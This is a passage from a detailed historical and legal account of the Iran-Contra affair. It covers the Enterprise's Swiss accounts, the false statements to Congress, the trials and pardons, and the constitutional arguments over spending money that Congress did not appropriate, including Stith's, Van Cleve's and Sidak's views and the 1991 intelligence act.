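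North first tried to interest the CIA in the *Erria*. In April 1986 Secord proposed to charter it to the agency for six months at $1.2 million, nearly four times what Hakim was paying to buy it. CIA officials objected to the price, thought the ship's earlier arms voyages made it insecure, and did not want to deal with Clines, who had been a business associate of Edwin Wilson, a former CIA officer convicted of selling arms to Libya. Poindexter's staff asked him to raise the matter with Casey, but Casey supported his officials' refusal.

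That summer, as Congress moved toward approving $100 million for the Contras, the partners tried to sell the supply operation too. Robert Dutton, who had replaced Gadd as manager, valued its planes, airstrip, munitions and spare parts at $4.089 million. He proposed that the CIA either buy everything for somewhat less or lease it for $311,500 a month plus extras, a rent that would have exceeded the value of the assets after about thirteen months.

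North considered the offer a bargain. He wrote to Poindexter on July 15 that it would be "simply ludicrous" to let the operation disappear because the CIA feared being tainted by it. He estimated that the agency would have to spend $8 million to $10 million of the new aid to replace it. He had a point about the delay and expense of starting again, but gifts meant for the Contras and proceeds from government missiles had paid for much of what he was offering. If the CIA had bought it, Congress's new appropriation would have gone to Secord and Hakim for property that the United States and the Contras had better claims to.

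Alan Fiers, head of the CIA's Central American task force, advised against the purchase. Poindexter agreed to speak to Casey, although he said he had told Casey's deputy, Robert Gates, that the private effort "should be phased out." The loss of Hasenfus's plane on October 5 ended the discussion, because CIA officials were publicly denying any connection with the flights. El Salvador expelled the crews. Honduras eventually took the planes, and the Salvadoran air force kept the parts from the warehouse.

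### Who could check the books, dismiss the managers or recover the money

Only Zucker's firm had the full accounts, and an audit would have examined the conduct of the firm's own clients. The CIA could confirm that it had received the Pentagon's price for the missiles, but not how much Iran had paid. Congress's auditors did not know the accounts existed, and Calero could not inspect them after the gifts stopped going through him.

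North could have demanded a financial statement, but he seems to have relied on what Secord and Hakim told him. In September 1986 he heard that there was too little money for the talks with the new Iranians, although the Enterprise had about $5.3 million. He later said the size of the balance surprised him. Hakim agreed under questioning that he had simply negotiated with himself when he set the owners' profits.

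Investigators had trouble understanding the Enterprise's accounts after the scandal broke. Hakim had told Zucker in 1986 to merge the partners' separate profit accounts, and the ledger Hakim gave Congress did not identify the payments to himself, Secord and Clines. The Independent Counsel's staff reconstructed those payments with help from Zucker's former assistant, who had coded the entries.

The government had some power over the people involved in the Enterprise but little over its property. Reagan could dismiss Poindexter, Poindexter could take North off the operation, and North could direct future gifts and missile payments elsewhere, but none of them could replace Hakim as the legal owner of the accounts.

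Hakim's arrangements for one $2 million reserve show how private the money had become. If he died, control would pass to Secord, and if Secord died, to North. After all three had died, their estates would divide what remained. Zucker's firm could not change these instructions without the consent of every beneficiary. North said he did not know about them, though he had once asked Secord what would happen to the money if both owners died in a plane crash. The United States was not a beneficiary, although much of the money in the reserves apparently came from the sale of American missiles.

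The United States had to ask Switzerland for help to keep the money from disappearing. Swiss authorities froze the accounts in December 1986, when sixteen of the twenty-one still had money in them. Secord said Hakim had the right to decide what to do with it, but that he himself would recommend giving it to a Contra fund named after Casey. North also wanted it to go to the Contras. Hakim claimed a substantial share for himself. He testified that if the United States had tried to end the Iran operation, he would have "put up a big fight" to keep as much of the money as he could.

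## How the operation was exposed and prosecuted

Investigators could not see the Enterprise's Swiss accounts until long after the operation had collapsed. While it was running, members of Congress who wanted to know what North was doing had to ask him or his superiors. They asked in 1985 and 1986 and received false answers both times.

### What officials told Congress

By the summer of 1985, newspapers were reporting that North was helping the Contras. The House Intelligence Committee and a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee asked the White House about the reports, and McFarlane replied that September and October in three letters that North helped write. The Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North* lists the letters' false claims that North had not sought money for the Contras, given them military advice or used his influence to help move their supplies. McFarlane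 also assured the Intelligence Committee that nobody on his staff had violated "the letter or spirit" of Boland II.

Some members of Congress remained suspicious. At a House-Senate conference in November 1985, Senator Patrick Leahy named North and asked whether the rules for the new year would stop the National Security Council from soliciting money. Lee Hamilton, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said they would. The members had no evidence that anyone was breaking the restriction.

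On June 8, 1986, the Miami Herald's *Despite ban, U.S. helping contras* reported that North oversaw a private support network. It described John Singlaub as the network's military adviser and Robert Owen, a former State Department consultant, as its courier. The article was right about the main government figure but wrongly credited conservative activists with raising almost $30 million, when most of the outside money had come from Saudi Arabia.

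The House took up a resolution of inquiry, a formal demand for information from the executive branch. Poindexter replied on July 21 that McFarlane's letters had been accurate. On August 6, members of the Intelligence Committee questioned North in the White House Situation Room, where he denied raising money for the Contras or giving them military advice. North later testified that he had warned Poindexter the members would ask about things he had orders never to reveal, and that Poindexter had answered, "You can handle it." Poindexter read a report of the meeting and messaged North, "Well done." According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*, Hamilton then told other members that the press allegations could not be proved.

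### The crash and the inquiries it set off

Congress resumed its inquiry only after October 5, 1986, when Nicaraguan soldiers shot down the supply plane carrying Eugene Hasenfus. Three crew members died, and Hasenfus told his captors that he worked for the CIA. Papers on board linked the plane to Southern Air Transport, a Miami airline that the CIA had once owned.

The administration denied any connection with the flight. Elliott Abrams and two CIA officials, Alan Fiers and Clair George, lied to congressional committees, saying they did not know who was behind the supply operation. Congress had forbidden such support but was days away from approving $100 million for the Contras, and Fiers later admitted that protecting this money was one reason for hiding the facts.

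Southern Air Transport had also carried arms for the Iran operation, so an investigation of the crash could expose both operations. The Customs Service traced the plane's purchase to the airline and served a broad subpoena for its records. *Iran-Contra Affair* describes one payment from one of the Enterprise's Swiss accounts that covered both the May 1986 flight to Tehran and a delivery of arms to Central America on the way back. Customs agents could have connected the two operations by following that payment.

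On October 9 North telephoned William Rosenblatt, the head of enforcement at Customs. He called the airline's staff "good guys" and said the plane had carried no arms when it left the United States. Rosenblatt relied on these assurances and narrowed the investigation to the aircraft and whether anyone had exported arms without a license. When agents served another subpoena on October 29, North complained that he was trying to get hostages out. Rosenblatt told him the investigation would continue.

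North also called the FBI, but Oliver Revell, the official he reached, still obtained permission to open a formal investigation. Poindexter then told Attorney General Meese that the Iran operation needed the airline's employees. At Meese's direction, the FBI was asked to suspend all but urgent work on the airline for ten days, starting on October 30. The suspension lasted several days longer because the FBI waited for Meese's permission to resume.

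Charles Allen at the CIA had begun to suspect that North was overcharging Iran and sending some of the money to the Contras. He raised the possibility of a diversion with the agency's deputy director, Robert Gates, on October 1 and with Casey on October 7. Roy Furmark, a business associate of the lender Adnan Khashoggi, visited Casey the same day and warned him that Ghorbanifar was threatening to talk to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

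Allen and a colleague later drafted a memorandum for Casey to send to Poindexter, describing Ghorbanifar's claim that money from the sales had gone to Central America. Casey never signed it, and Allen said it had fallen into the wrong outbox. According to North, Casey responded to Furmark's warning by telling North to clean things up, and North began shredding documents in earnest.

### The discovery of the diversion

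After the Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales on November 3, officials concentrated on hiding the HAWK missile shipment of November 1985, which might have been illegal. They prepared a false chronology in which the Americans involved believed the cargo was oil-drilling equipment. On November 21 Poindexter told both intelligence committees that no American official had known before January 1986 that the shipment contained missiles.

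Meese began an inquiry the same day, and Poindexter told North about it. North assured Poindexter that he had destroyed every document describing the diversion. But that weekend Justice Department officials searching North's files found his April memorandum on the plan. "I missed one," North later told McFarlane. When Meese questioned North on November 23, North admitted the diversion but falsely claimed that the National Security Council staff had played no part in it.

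Meese announced the diversion two days later but had not secured the staff's offices. North's secretary, Fawn Hall, smuggled documents out of the White House that day, and North left with notebooks covering almost three years. He and Poindexter also deleted 5,748 computer messages in the last week or so of November. Investigators recovered most of them from White House backup tapes, which the two men had overlooked.

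None of these discoveries came from a budget control. Appropriations law tracks money as it leaves the Treasury, but the Contra operation ran mainly on money that had never entered it. The Pentagon's accounts balanced, and the Treasury could not detect that $16 million was missing because it had never been informed of the money.

The operation was also vulnerable to exposure because it had to fly planes over hostile territory and its arms sales left foreign lenders unpaid. Without those risks, North could probably have kept it secret for longer.

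### The Tower board, the hearings and the price of testimony

Reagan appointed the Tower Commission in late 1986. Two former senators, John Tower and Edmund Muskie, served on it with Brent Scowcroft, who had once been national security adviser himself. The commission questioned Reagan and Bush but had to report before the Swiss bank records became available.

The House and Senate each created a select committee in January 1987, and the two held joint public hearings starting in May. Meanwhile, Walsh, the independent counsel, was conducting the criminal investigation. The Office of Independent Counsel's *History of the Investigation* describes a conflict between these efforts. The committees wanted a report by November so that the scandal would not hang over the president, but Walsh needed more time, and the Swiss authorities did not release the bank records until November 3.

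North, Poindexter and Hakim refused to testify, citing their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Congress could compel them to testify by granting use immunity, which bars prosecutors from using a witness's testimony, or evidence derived from it, against that witness. Reagan had suggested immunity for North and Poindexter in December 1986, saying their testimony would clear him. Walsh warned the committees that immunity could make the men impossible to prosecute.

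The committees granted immunity but agreed to delay the most important testimony. Walsh used the time to file evidence under seal with a court, so that he could later prove he had obtained it independently of the immunized testimony. His trial staff then avoided all coverage of the hearings and logged any exposure, even a glimpse of a headline. In June 1987 he considered indicting the men before North testified. The charges would have included conspiracy to violate the Boland Amendment, but he decided to wait for the bank records he needed to charge the diversion.

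North refused to answer questions in private before his public testimony, and the committees agreed to hear him only in public. When they questioned him on national television in July, they therefore had no earlier statement to check his answers against. Much of what the public learned about the affair came from the hearings, and North became a popular figure. In their final report, the committees' majority and minority disagreed on whether anyone had violated the Boland Amendments.

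### Why no jury heard the conspiracy charge

On March 16, 1988, a grand jury returned a 23-count indictment against North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim. Count One charged them with conspiring to defraud the United States. The Supreme Court had held in 1924 that this crime includes obstructing a lawful function of government by "deceit, craft or trickery," even if the government loses no money. The functions the men allegedly obstructed included Congress's control of appropriations and its oversight of covert action. The count also accused them of creating a secret fund from the missile sales and of endangering the hostages by overcharging Iran.

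The ban in Boland II carried no criminal penalty, and lawyers disputed whether it covered the National Security Council staff. Count One avoided both problems because it required Walsh to prove that the defendants had used deceit to keep Congress from doing its work, whether or not they had violated the ban. The Justice Department supported North's attempt to have the count dismissed. Judge Gerhard Gesell called that support "unprecedented" and upheld the charge.

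Classified evidence then prevented a trial on the central charges. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge decides which secrets a defendant needs for a fair trial. If the attorney general refuses to release them and offers no adequate substitute, the judge can dismiss the charge. North asked to use an enormous number of documents without explaining their relevance, and Judge Gesell limited him to 300. But in December 1988 Gesell ruled that using the evidence for the central charges would require revealing the names of certain Latin American countries and the exact text of some intelligence reports, including Iran's complaints about being overcharged.

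Walsh gave Attorney General Richard Thornburgh press reports and a book to show that the information was already public, but the intelligence agencies still refused to release it. Walsh agreed to drop Counts One and Two, which charged the theft of the missile money, and the administration tacitly agreed not to block disclosure of the country names he needed for the other charges. Gesell dismissed both counts on January 13, 1989. According to the New York Review of Books, they were originally considered the most serious charges against North.

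The agencies had some reason to protect the intelligence reports, whose wording could reveal a source, but much less reason to withhold the names of countries whose roles were publicly known. The law let the administration decide what to disclose, even though its own officials were on trial and Walsh held his post because of its conflict of interest. Executive control over disclosure later ended the case against Joseph Fernandez, the CIA station chief in Costa Rica, as well.

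### The trials and appeals

North stood trial in 1989 on the twelve remaining counts. He admitted lying to Congress and shredding documents but said that his superiors had approved his actions and that he had never thought them criminal. On May 4 the jury convicted him of three felonies: aiding the obstruction of Congress in November 1986, destroying documents, and accepting the home security system from Secord. It acquitted him on all five counts of deceiving Congress about the Contras in 1985 and 1986.

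North's three convictions carried a theoretical maximum of ten years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *THE NORTH VERDICT*. Gesell gave him two years of probation, a $150,000 fine and 1,200 hours of community service. The judge called North a "low-ranking subordinate" of "a few cynical superiors" and thought the jurors had given him the benefit of the doubt because others were escaping punishment.

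In July 1990 an appeals court set aside North's convictions by two votes to one. It accepted that Walsh's staff had not used North's testimony to Congress, but held that the trial witnesses might have used it to refresh their memories or shape their accounts. To save the convictions, prosecutors would have had to show, line by line if necessary, that North's testimony had not influenced the witnesses. Chief Judge Patricia Wald wrote in dissent that this requirement made it "virtually impossible" to try a witness whom Congress had immunized.

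Many of Walsh's witnesses sympathized with North; Singlaub had saluted him in front of the jury. At a new hearing in 1991, McFarlane said that North's televised testimony had "colored" his own evidence at the trial, and Walsh agreed to drop the case.

In April 1990 a jury convicted Poindexter of five felonies, including obstruction of Congress over his July 1986 letters, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison. In November 1991 an appeals court reversed his convictions too, because of his own immunized testimony.

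### The pardons and the final tally

As the trials ended, Walsh's staff began to find notes that senior officials had not handed over in 1987. Caspar Weinberger had told the staff he had not routinely taken notes after his first year as secretary of defense. In late 1991 investigators found about 7,000 pages of his handwritten notes in the Library of Congress, nearly 1,700 of them from 1985 and 1986. A grand jury indicted him in June 1992 on charges that he had lied about the arms sales, his notes and his knowledge of the Saudi contribution.

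On December 24, 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned Weinberger less than two weeks before his trial. He also pardoned Duane Clarridge, a CIA official awaiting trial over his statements about the November 1985 missile shipment, and four people who had been convicted. The pardons prevented the last two trials. Weinberger's lawyers had indicated they would call Bush as a witness, and Bush had disclosed that month that he had kept a diary that investigators had requested years earlier. Walsh suspected that the pardons might have been meant to prevent further revelations, but he found no evidence of corruption.

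Walsh charged fourteen people in all. The National Archives counts four defendants in the main case and ten others.

| Defendant | Convictions, or charges if not convicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oliver North | Obstruction, destroying documents, illegal gratuity | Reversed, then dismissed |
| John Poindexter | Conspiracy, obstruction, false statements | Reversed |
| Robert McFarlane | Withholding information from Congress | Pardoned |
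| Elliott Abrams | Withholding information from Congress | Pardoned |
| Alan Fiers | Withholding information from Congress | Pardoned |
| Clair George | False statements and perjury before Congress | Pardoned |
| Caspar Weinberger | Charged with obstruction, perjury, false statements | Pardoned before trial |
| Duane Clarridge | Charged with perjury, false statements | Pardoned before trial |
| Joseph Fernandez | Charged with obstruction, false statements | Dismissed over classified evidence |
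| Richard Secord | False statement to Congress | Conviction stood |
| Albert Hakim | Supplementing North's salary | Conviction stood |
| Thomas Clines | Tax offenses | Conviction stood |
| Carl Channell | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Conviction stood |
| Richard Miller | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Conviction stood |

The fourteen defendants included nine government officials. Eleven defendants were convicted, but courts overturned two of the convictions and President George H. W. Bush pardoned four more of those convicted. The five remaining convictions were all of private citizens.

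### Whether anyone was punished for evading the ban

No court punished anyone for evading the appropriations ban itself. The officials were mostly convicted of deceiving Congress or obstructing its inquiries, and the private citizens of tax offenses, supplementing North's pay and making a false statement. The closest case was that of Hakim's shell company, Lake Resources, which pleaded guilty over the diverted missile money. The charge was theft of government property, so it would not have covered the much larger sums that Saudi Arabia gave.

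Fernandez's case most clearly shows the gap between what the ban prohibited and what prosecutors charged. He worked for the CIA, which Boland II named, and the Office of Independent Counsel concluded that he did exactly what the ban prohibited by helping with the Costa Rican airstrip and promising the Contras military supplies. But he was to stand trial for lying about his activities to the CIA's inspector general and the Tower board.

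The penalties for lying were light as well. McFarlane pleaded guilty to withholding information in connection with his 1985 denials. *Reagan/Bush Iran/Contra Scandal (1993)* records his sentence as two years of probation, a $20,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Abrams, who had concealed his request to Brunei, received two years of probation and 100 hours of community service.

Gesell's rulings gave future officials some reason for caution. He held that false statements in official letters to congressional committees could be crimes, and that lying in an informal, unsworn briefing could count as obstruction. He also held that officials could commit a crime by conspiring to deceive Congress about a covert program, even if the law they were evading carried no penalty. But no jury ever tried that conspiracy charge, and because it required proof of deceit, an official who openly used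 outside money and told Congress that the president had the power to do so could not be convicted of it.

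## Whether a president may spend money Congress did not appropriate

No court decided whether the Constitution allowed the Contra operation. Boland II was only a statute, and lawyers disputed what it covered. Members of the congressional committees also disagreed about the more lasting question of whether a president may use money from other sources to continue an operation that Congress has refused to fund.

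A simplified version of the Saudi gifts helps to test their arguments. Suppose Congress refuses to pay for a rebel army abroad, so the president asks a friendly king for help, and the king agrees to give $10 million of his own money. The king could give it directly to the rebels to spend as they like, or to a company whose spending an American official directs.

### The committees' argument

The majority on the committees, made up of the Democrats and three Republican senators, argued roughly as follows:

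1. The executive branch may spend public money only if Congress has appropriated it.
2. Money that officials raise and control for a government purpose is public money, whoever gave it and wherever they keep it.
3. North and his colleagues raised money for the Contras and controlled how the Enterprise spent it.

They had therefore spent public money without an appropriation, which the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair called "a flagrant violation of the appropriations clause of the Constitution."

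The dispute is mainly about what makes money public. The majority argued that if gifts did not count, a president could respond to a refusal from Congress by raising money abroad for "armies, military actions, arms systems, and even domestic programs." George Van Cleve, who had been the chief lawyer for the Republican minority on the House committee, objected in *The Constitutionality of the Solicitation or Control of Third-Country Funds* (1988) that an argument from consequences was not legal authority. He pointed out that the majority had cited general remarks by the framers, some statutes and some opinions of the head of GAO, none of which settled whether the Appropriations Clause covers foreign money.

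Much of the better authority comes from lawyers who worked for presidents and had little reason to favor Congress. The legal scholar Zachary Price collects examples in *Public Functions and Private Resources* (2026). In 1877 Congress adjourned without funding the Army beyond June, and President Rutherford Hayes asked whether private citizens could pay for it. Attorney General Charles Devens said no, because money given to the Treasury could not be withdrawn without an appropriation, and paying the Army directly would be an attempt "to do indirectly that which Congress should have provided for by positive appropriation." Devens relied partly on the moral duty to repay such donors, so his reasoning applies less clearly to a donor, such as a king, who does not want repayment. The issue arose again in October 2025, when President Donald Trump said a private donor had given $130 million for military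 pay during a government shutdown.

In 1984, a federal appeals court decided a case that more closely resembled the Enterprise. The Federal Aviation Administration had waived certain landing fees at Dulles airport for airlines that paid into a separate trust fund, which then bought buses for the airport. The court held that the $3 million belonged to the Treasury and that the agency had evaded the appropriations process. The Justice Department had taken an even stricter view in 1978, when it advised that undercover FBI agents must deposit in the Treasury their winnings from a single hand of an illegal card game. Congress responded with a law that let the FBI spend such proceeds on the operations that produced them.

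The principle also has early support in foreign affairs. In December 1790 Secretary of State Thomas Jefferson reported to Congress on American sailors held captive in North Africa. He wrote that "it rests with Congress to decide between war, tribute, and ransom," and that Congress would have to set the amount of any payment.

The majority's argument makes the $10 million public money if the king in the example pays a company that an American official directs, but not if he pays the rebels directly. The majority conceded that the Constitution did not stop a president from "urging other countries to give money directly to the Contras." It also called soliciting foreign money for a policy Congress had rejected "dangerous and improper," and Van Cleve could not tell whether "improper" meant unlawful. The majority's constitutional argument was strong against the Enterprise but much weaker against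 the Saudi money, the Contras' largest source of outside funds, because the Saudis had paid it into Calero's accounts.

### Stith's two principles

Kate Stith of Yale Law School developed a fuller theory for the majority's position in *Congress' Power of the Purse*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1988. She derived two rules from the Constitution. Her "Principle of the Public Fisc" treats all money received by any part of the government, "from whatever source," as public. Her "Principle of Appropriations Control" forbids anyone to spend public money without authority from Congress.

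If gifts were not public money, an agency could keep them in its own account and ignore Congress. Requiring agencies to deposit gifts in the Treasury would also accomplish nothing if they could spend public money without an appropriation. An agency therefore needs Congress's permission both to accept a gift and to spend it. Just Security explains that even when a statute allows an agency to accept a gift, spending it violates the Antideficiency Act unless the law also authorizes the spending.

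Stith's rules are harder to apply to free labor. The Antideficiency Act prohibits "voluntary services," but GAO and the executive branch take this to mean work done in the hope of later payment. Stith observed that the government had in effect read the Act as permission to accept services that are truly free. An agency may therefore be able to accept a donor's labor even where it could not keep the donor's check, but it still needs appropriated money for the volunteer's office, computer and telephone.

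The hardest problem for Stith arises when Congress refuses to fund something the Constitution assigns to the president, such as granting pardons. She answered that Congress has a duty to provide the money, but that the president may not take it from the Treasury if Congress refuses. On her account, Congress would be violating the Constitution, and the president would have no legal remedy.

Price tries to fix this by dividing the president's powers according to whether he could exercise them alone. A president needs no staff to veto a bill or pardon a prisoner, so Congress cannot block those acts by withholding money, or stop him from accepting outside help with them. Fighting a war, enforcing the law and giving foreign aid all require large resources. Congress can therefore limit the resources for these, and the president cannot escape the limit by finding resources elsewhere. Price admits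 that diplomacy fits the scheme awkwardly, because a president can speak to a king without help but usually sends officials whose salaries Congress pays.

Stith's principles give the same results in the example as the majority's argument. If the king pays the rebels, no part of the American government receives his money, so it never becomes public money. If he pays a company under an official's direction, the result depends on whether the government can "receive" money it never holds. The Justice Department concluded in 1980 that it can, in a case about a polluter that would have given money to a conservation group instead of paying damages to the government. The department advised that the money would count as received if an agency could have accepted it and kept the discretion to direct its use.

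That test could extend to some direct gifts, because McFarlane chose the account the Saudis paid into. But the Saudis owed the United States nothing, whereas the polluter faced a claim by it. Treating every gift that an American suggests as the Treasury's money would stretch the test considerably.

### The minority's defense of presidential power

Eight of the committees' Republicans, including Representative Dick Cheney, signed a minority report. They thought any judgment of the affair depended on one's view of the proper roles of the president and Congress in foreign policy. As Van Cleve summarizes their constitutional argument on foreign contributions, the president's power to deal with other governments includes telling them what he wants and asking them to support it. Because Congress cannot remove by statute a power that the Constitution gives the president, they argued, a law that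 stopped him from asking the Saudi king for money would be invalid. They also argued that he could delegate the asking to his staff.

This is a good argument for protecting conversations between governments, which Congress could hardly police without supervising diplomacy, but it does not establish that the president may spend the money those conversations produce. Van Cleve, who helped make the argument, warned that its implications were "narrow" and that others had used similar reasoning to claim much more.

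Some defenders of the operation went further and read the Appropriations Clause as covering only money "drawn from the Treasury." North testified that a ban on spending appropriated funds left him free to use other money. Van Cleve agreed that the clause's words do not cover a foreign state's money. On the strictest version of this reading, the official in the example could take the king's $10 million, choose the rifles and hire the pilots, as long as he never deposited the money in the Treasury. The legal scholar Saikrishna Prakash, whom Price quotes, replies that the clause would be "toothless" if officials could avoid it by keeping money outside the Treasury.

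Price concedes that the strict reading would still leave Congress with some power, because taxes raise far more than any private donor could give. That power would matter for an operation on the scale of a major war, but much less for one that a single ally could finance, such as the Contras' war.

Van Cleve also rejected the strict reading, for a stronger reason than any the majority offered. An English king personally owned land and income that he could spend on affairs of state, but an American president owns nothing by virtue of his office and acts as a trustee for the public. Any money he acquires or controls as president must therefore belong to the United States. The same is true of his subordinates, who cannot have greater rights than he does. Van Cleve concluded that officials could not constitutionally control foreign contributions without Congress's approval, whether the Contras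 or the Enterprise held the money.

Van Cleve saw a gray area between asking for money and controlling it. Officials might advise the rebels on how to spend the king's gift, as North advised Calero before July 1985. Van Cleve thought the Constitution protected general advice about strategy as part of diplomacy. In his view, Congress could forbid tactical military advice outside a declared war, but only if the ban explicitly covered the president and his staff. Boland II did not name the staff, so it might have failed this test. Van Cleve declined to apply his conclusions to the affair.

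### Sidak's constitutional minimum

In *The President's Power of the Purse* (1989), J. Gregory Sidak, a Washington lawyer, defended a power to spend money from the Treasury itself. He argued that if Congress fails to appropriate the minimum a president needs to carry out his constitutional duties and powers, the president may commit the government to pay it anyway. Sidak thought Congress had learned that it could frustrate almost any presidential action by attaching a proviso that no funds be spent on it.

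Sidak's case rests partly on the text. The Appropriations Clause is in section 9 of Article I, which mostly limits Congress, rather than section 8, which lists its powers. Sidak inferred that the clause gives Congress a duty to guard public money and account for it, not a veto over the president. The clause also requires appropriations "made by Law" without specifying a statute. Since the Constitution is also law, Sidak argued that it might itself authorize spending on duties it imposes. He criticized the majority for quoting James Madison's praise of the power of the purse while omitting a passage in which Madison described how Parliament had used it to reduce the other branches' powers.

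William Barr, then an assistant attorney general, made a related argument on a panel published as Meese, Barr and colleagues' *The Appropriations Power and the Necessary and Proper Clause* (1990). He imagined Congress giving the secretary of state $50,000 for negotiations with France, $1 for Britain and nothing for Spain. Congress would then, he argued, be making the president's decisions about foreign relations while appearing only to set a budget. Barr tentatively suggested that the Appropriations Clause might only require a law before money leaves the Treasury, and that any power to divide up the money must come from elsewhere in the Constitution.

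The National Constitution Center agrees that the Appropriations Clause is not technically a grant of power. It finds Congress's power to control spending in the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out the government's powers. On that view, Congress could specify the purpose, amount and timing of spending even without the Appropriations Clause.

Sidak's theory offers surprisingly little support to the official who spends the king's money. Sidak accepted the "basic validity" of Stith's principle that money the government receives is public, whatever its source. The minimum spending he would allow without an appropriation might cover an envoy's trip to see the king, even if Congress had forbidden the trip. It would cover the rebels' rifles only if arming the rebels were part of the president's constitutional duties or powers, and only to the extent strictly necessary.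 That would be hard to show for a foreign army that Congress had debated and refused to support, since the Constitution gives Congress the powers to declare war and raise armies.

Sidak also relied on a line of presidents and attorneys general going back to George Washington. Presidents did sometimes spend money before seeking Congress's approval. In 1794 Washington unlawfully used military funds to put down the Whiskey Rebellion, a tax revolt in Pennsylvania, but he then reported what he had done and asked Congress for its support. Price argues that such cases confirm Congress's authority, because the presidents involved left the final decision to Congress.

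Louis Fisher, a Library of Congress researcher who had helped prepare the majority report, said on the panel with Barr that a president who thought Boland II unconstitutional should have said so. Reagan could have vetoed the omnibus spending bill that contained it, as he had vetoed others, or signed it with a statement of his objection. North and Poindexter instead hid the Contra operation. According to Fisher, neither the White House nor the Justice Department ever suggested that the amendment was unconstitutional.

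The evidence favors the view that money becomes public when officials control it. The majority, Stith and Van Cleve all held that such money needs an appropriation, and Sidak's theory does not clearly contradict them. Under this view, the Appropriations Clause does not cover the king's direct gift. Van Cleve estimated that foreign governments supplied about 90 percent of the Contras' financing while American aid was cut off, so Congress had good reason to seek a statutory remedy.

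### The limits on trading aid for support

The Pell Amendment, part of the foreign aid law of August 1985, banned trading American aid or arms sales for help to the Contras. If it had been in force that February, it would have forbidden Reagan's plan to reward Honduras with faster aid. It would not have stopped McFarlane from describing the Contras' needs to Prince Bandar, because McFarlane offered nothing in return for the Saudi money.

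In 1989, Congress tried to write a rule that was not limited to Nicaragua. President Bush vetoed the first version on November 19 because he feared it would interfere with officials' conversations with other governments, though his veto message said he was "sensitive to the concerns" behind it. Two days later, after further negotiation, he signed a foreign aid appropriation with a revised section 582, which included language protecting such conversations.

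Under the new rule, which Meese and colleagues reproduce, no money in the act could go to a foreign government or person "in exchange for" an action that would be "expressly prohibited by a provision of United States law" if American officials did it themselves. In the example, if a statute expressly prohibited American officials from arming the rebels, the president could not give the king American aid as payment for arming them.

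Had section 582 been in force in 1985, it would have been the biggest problem for the arrangements with Guatemala and Honduras. North's memorandum describing the "real purpose" of aid to Guatemala would have been strong evidence of an exchange. Even so, a government lawyer could have argued that Boland II restricted spending by certain agencies and did not expressly prohibit false arms certificates or the use of Honduran territory. The rule would again not have affected the Saudis, because the United States was not paying them with aid. It puts pressure on countries that need American money, so it may have little effect on a country rich enough to finance a war for the president.

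### The intelligence act of 1991

Congress changed the rules for covert action in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1991, which Bush signed in August 1991. The act adopted several of the committees' recommendations, including that covert operations require a finding regardless of where their funds come from.

| Rule in the 1991 act | What it would have changed in 1985 |
|---|---|
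| A finding must be in writing, or put in writing within 48 hours if there is no time beforehand | Reagan could not have run the Contra operation on an oral instruction to keep the rebels together "body and soul" |
| A finding may not approve an action that "already has occurred" | The finding of December 5, 1985, could not have approved the CIA's part in the November missile flight |
| A finding must state whether an outside party will "fund or otherwise participate in any significant way" | A finding for the Contra operation would have had to disclose that others were paying for it |
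| A finding may not authorize a violation of the Constitution or any statute | Reagan could not have used a finding to override Boland II |
| No money "appropriated for, or otherwise available to," any part of the government may go to a covert action without a finding | North could not have relied on the foreign and private origin of the money |

The rule on funds also covers money that someone in the government "directed to be expended." That phrase describes what North did with the Enterprise's accounts better than anything in Boland II. The rules apply to every department, agency or entity of the government that carries out a covert action, so the National Security Council staff could not have claimed an exemption on the ground that it was not an intelligence agency.

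Under these requirements, Reagan could have signed a finding in 1985 and reported it, and the intelligence committees would have learned that outsiders were financing a war Congress had stopped funding. If he had continued without a finding, he would have broken a law that clearly applied to his staff. The act would not have stopped North from lying, but it would have removed his main legal excuses.

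A separate provision of the act, however, allows intelligence agencies to spend money that Congress has not appropriated if they report the activity under procedures agreed with the intelligence committees. This general permission provides the congressional authorization that Stith's second principle calls for, but it does so in advance and without Congress setting the amount. Members who learn of an operation this way can still object, but they must act to stop it, whereas under an ordinary appropriation the president has to persuade them before it starts.

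### The gaps that remain

The king's direct gift to the rebels can still fall outside all these rules. The committees had recommended that asking a foreign country or private citizen to carry out a covert action for the United States should count as a covert action. Congress put this into an intelligence bill in 1990, but Bush refused to sign the bill. He objected that nobody could tell which diplomatic conversations would count as requests, and that the uncertainty would inhibit diplomats. Congress left the provision out of the 1991 act, which also excludes traditional diplomatic activities from its definition of covert action. If the president only asks for the gift, and the United States plays no part in delivering or spending the money, the White House can argue that the United States has undertaken no covert action and needs no finding.

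Even when a finding is necessary, it need only state whether an outside party will take part, although the committees had wanted Congress to learn who the party was. The act also kept the old rule that notice be given in a "timely fashion" instead of adopting the 48-hour limit the committees had recommended. In October 1989 Bush had written to the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman that he would normally give notice beforehand, and in rare cases within a few days. He would rely on his constitutional powers if he withheld notice longer. The letter promised earlier notice than the Reagan administration had given in practice, but it reserved the power to withhold notice that had caused the trouble under Reagan.

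Presidents can also interpret a law narrowly when they sign it. Section 582 prohibits aid given "in exchange for" a forbidden action. Bush's signing statement read this as banning aid given on the "express condition" that a country provide specific assistance to a third country. That reading would allow an unspoken understanding. Bush said his interpretation followed the debates in Congress. A signing statement cannot change a statute, but officials are likely to follow the president's reading until a court rejects it.

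Courts seldom get the chance to decide whether a president may spend money Congress did not appropriate. According to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), one long-standing view is that lawsuits are largely unnecessary because Congress can enforce its wishes through oversight and the next year's budget. *Reviving the Power of the Purse* (2018) finds that Congress's power over spending has so far been an ineffective check on presidents in national security. It argues that members of Congress may be able to sue over unappropriated spending if courts relax the rules on who can bring a case.

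Congress can use the budget to make the executive branch follow a law when their dispute is in the open. In 1984 Reagan signed a law on government contracts but said that one provision was unconstitutional, and his budget director told agencies not to comply with it. The Justice Department indicated that it would not carry out the provision even if a district judge upheld it. Representative Jack Brooks then won adoption of an amendment that removed all funds for the Office of the Attorney General from the department's authorization bill, and the department announced that it would comply. Congress lacked this leverage over the Contra operation in the summer of 1985, because it did not know who was paying for the Contras and the Enterprise did not need money from Congress.

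## Covert operations paid for by CIA companies and allied governments

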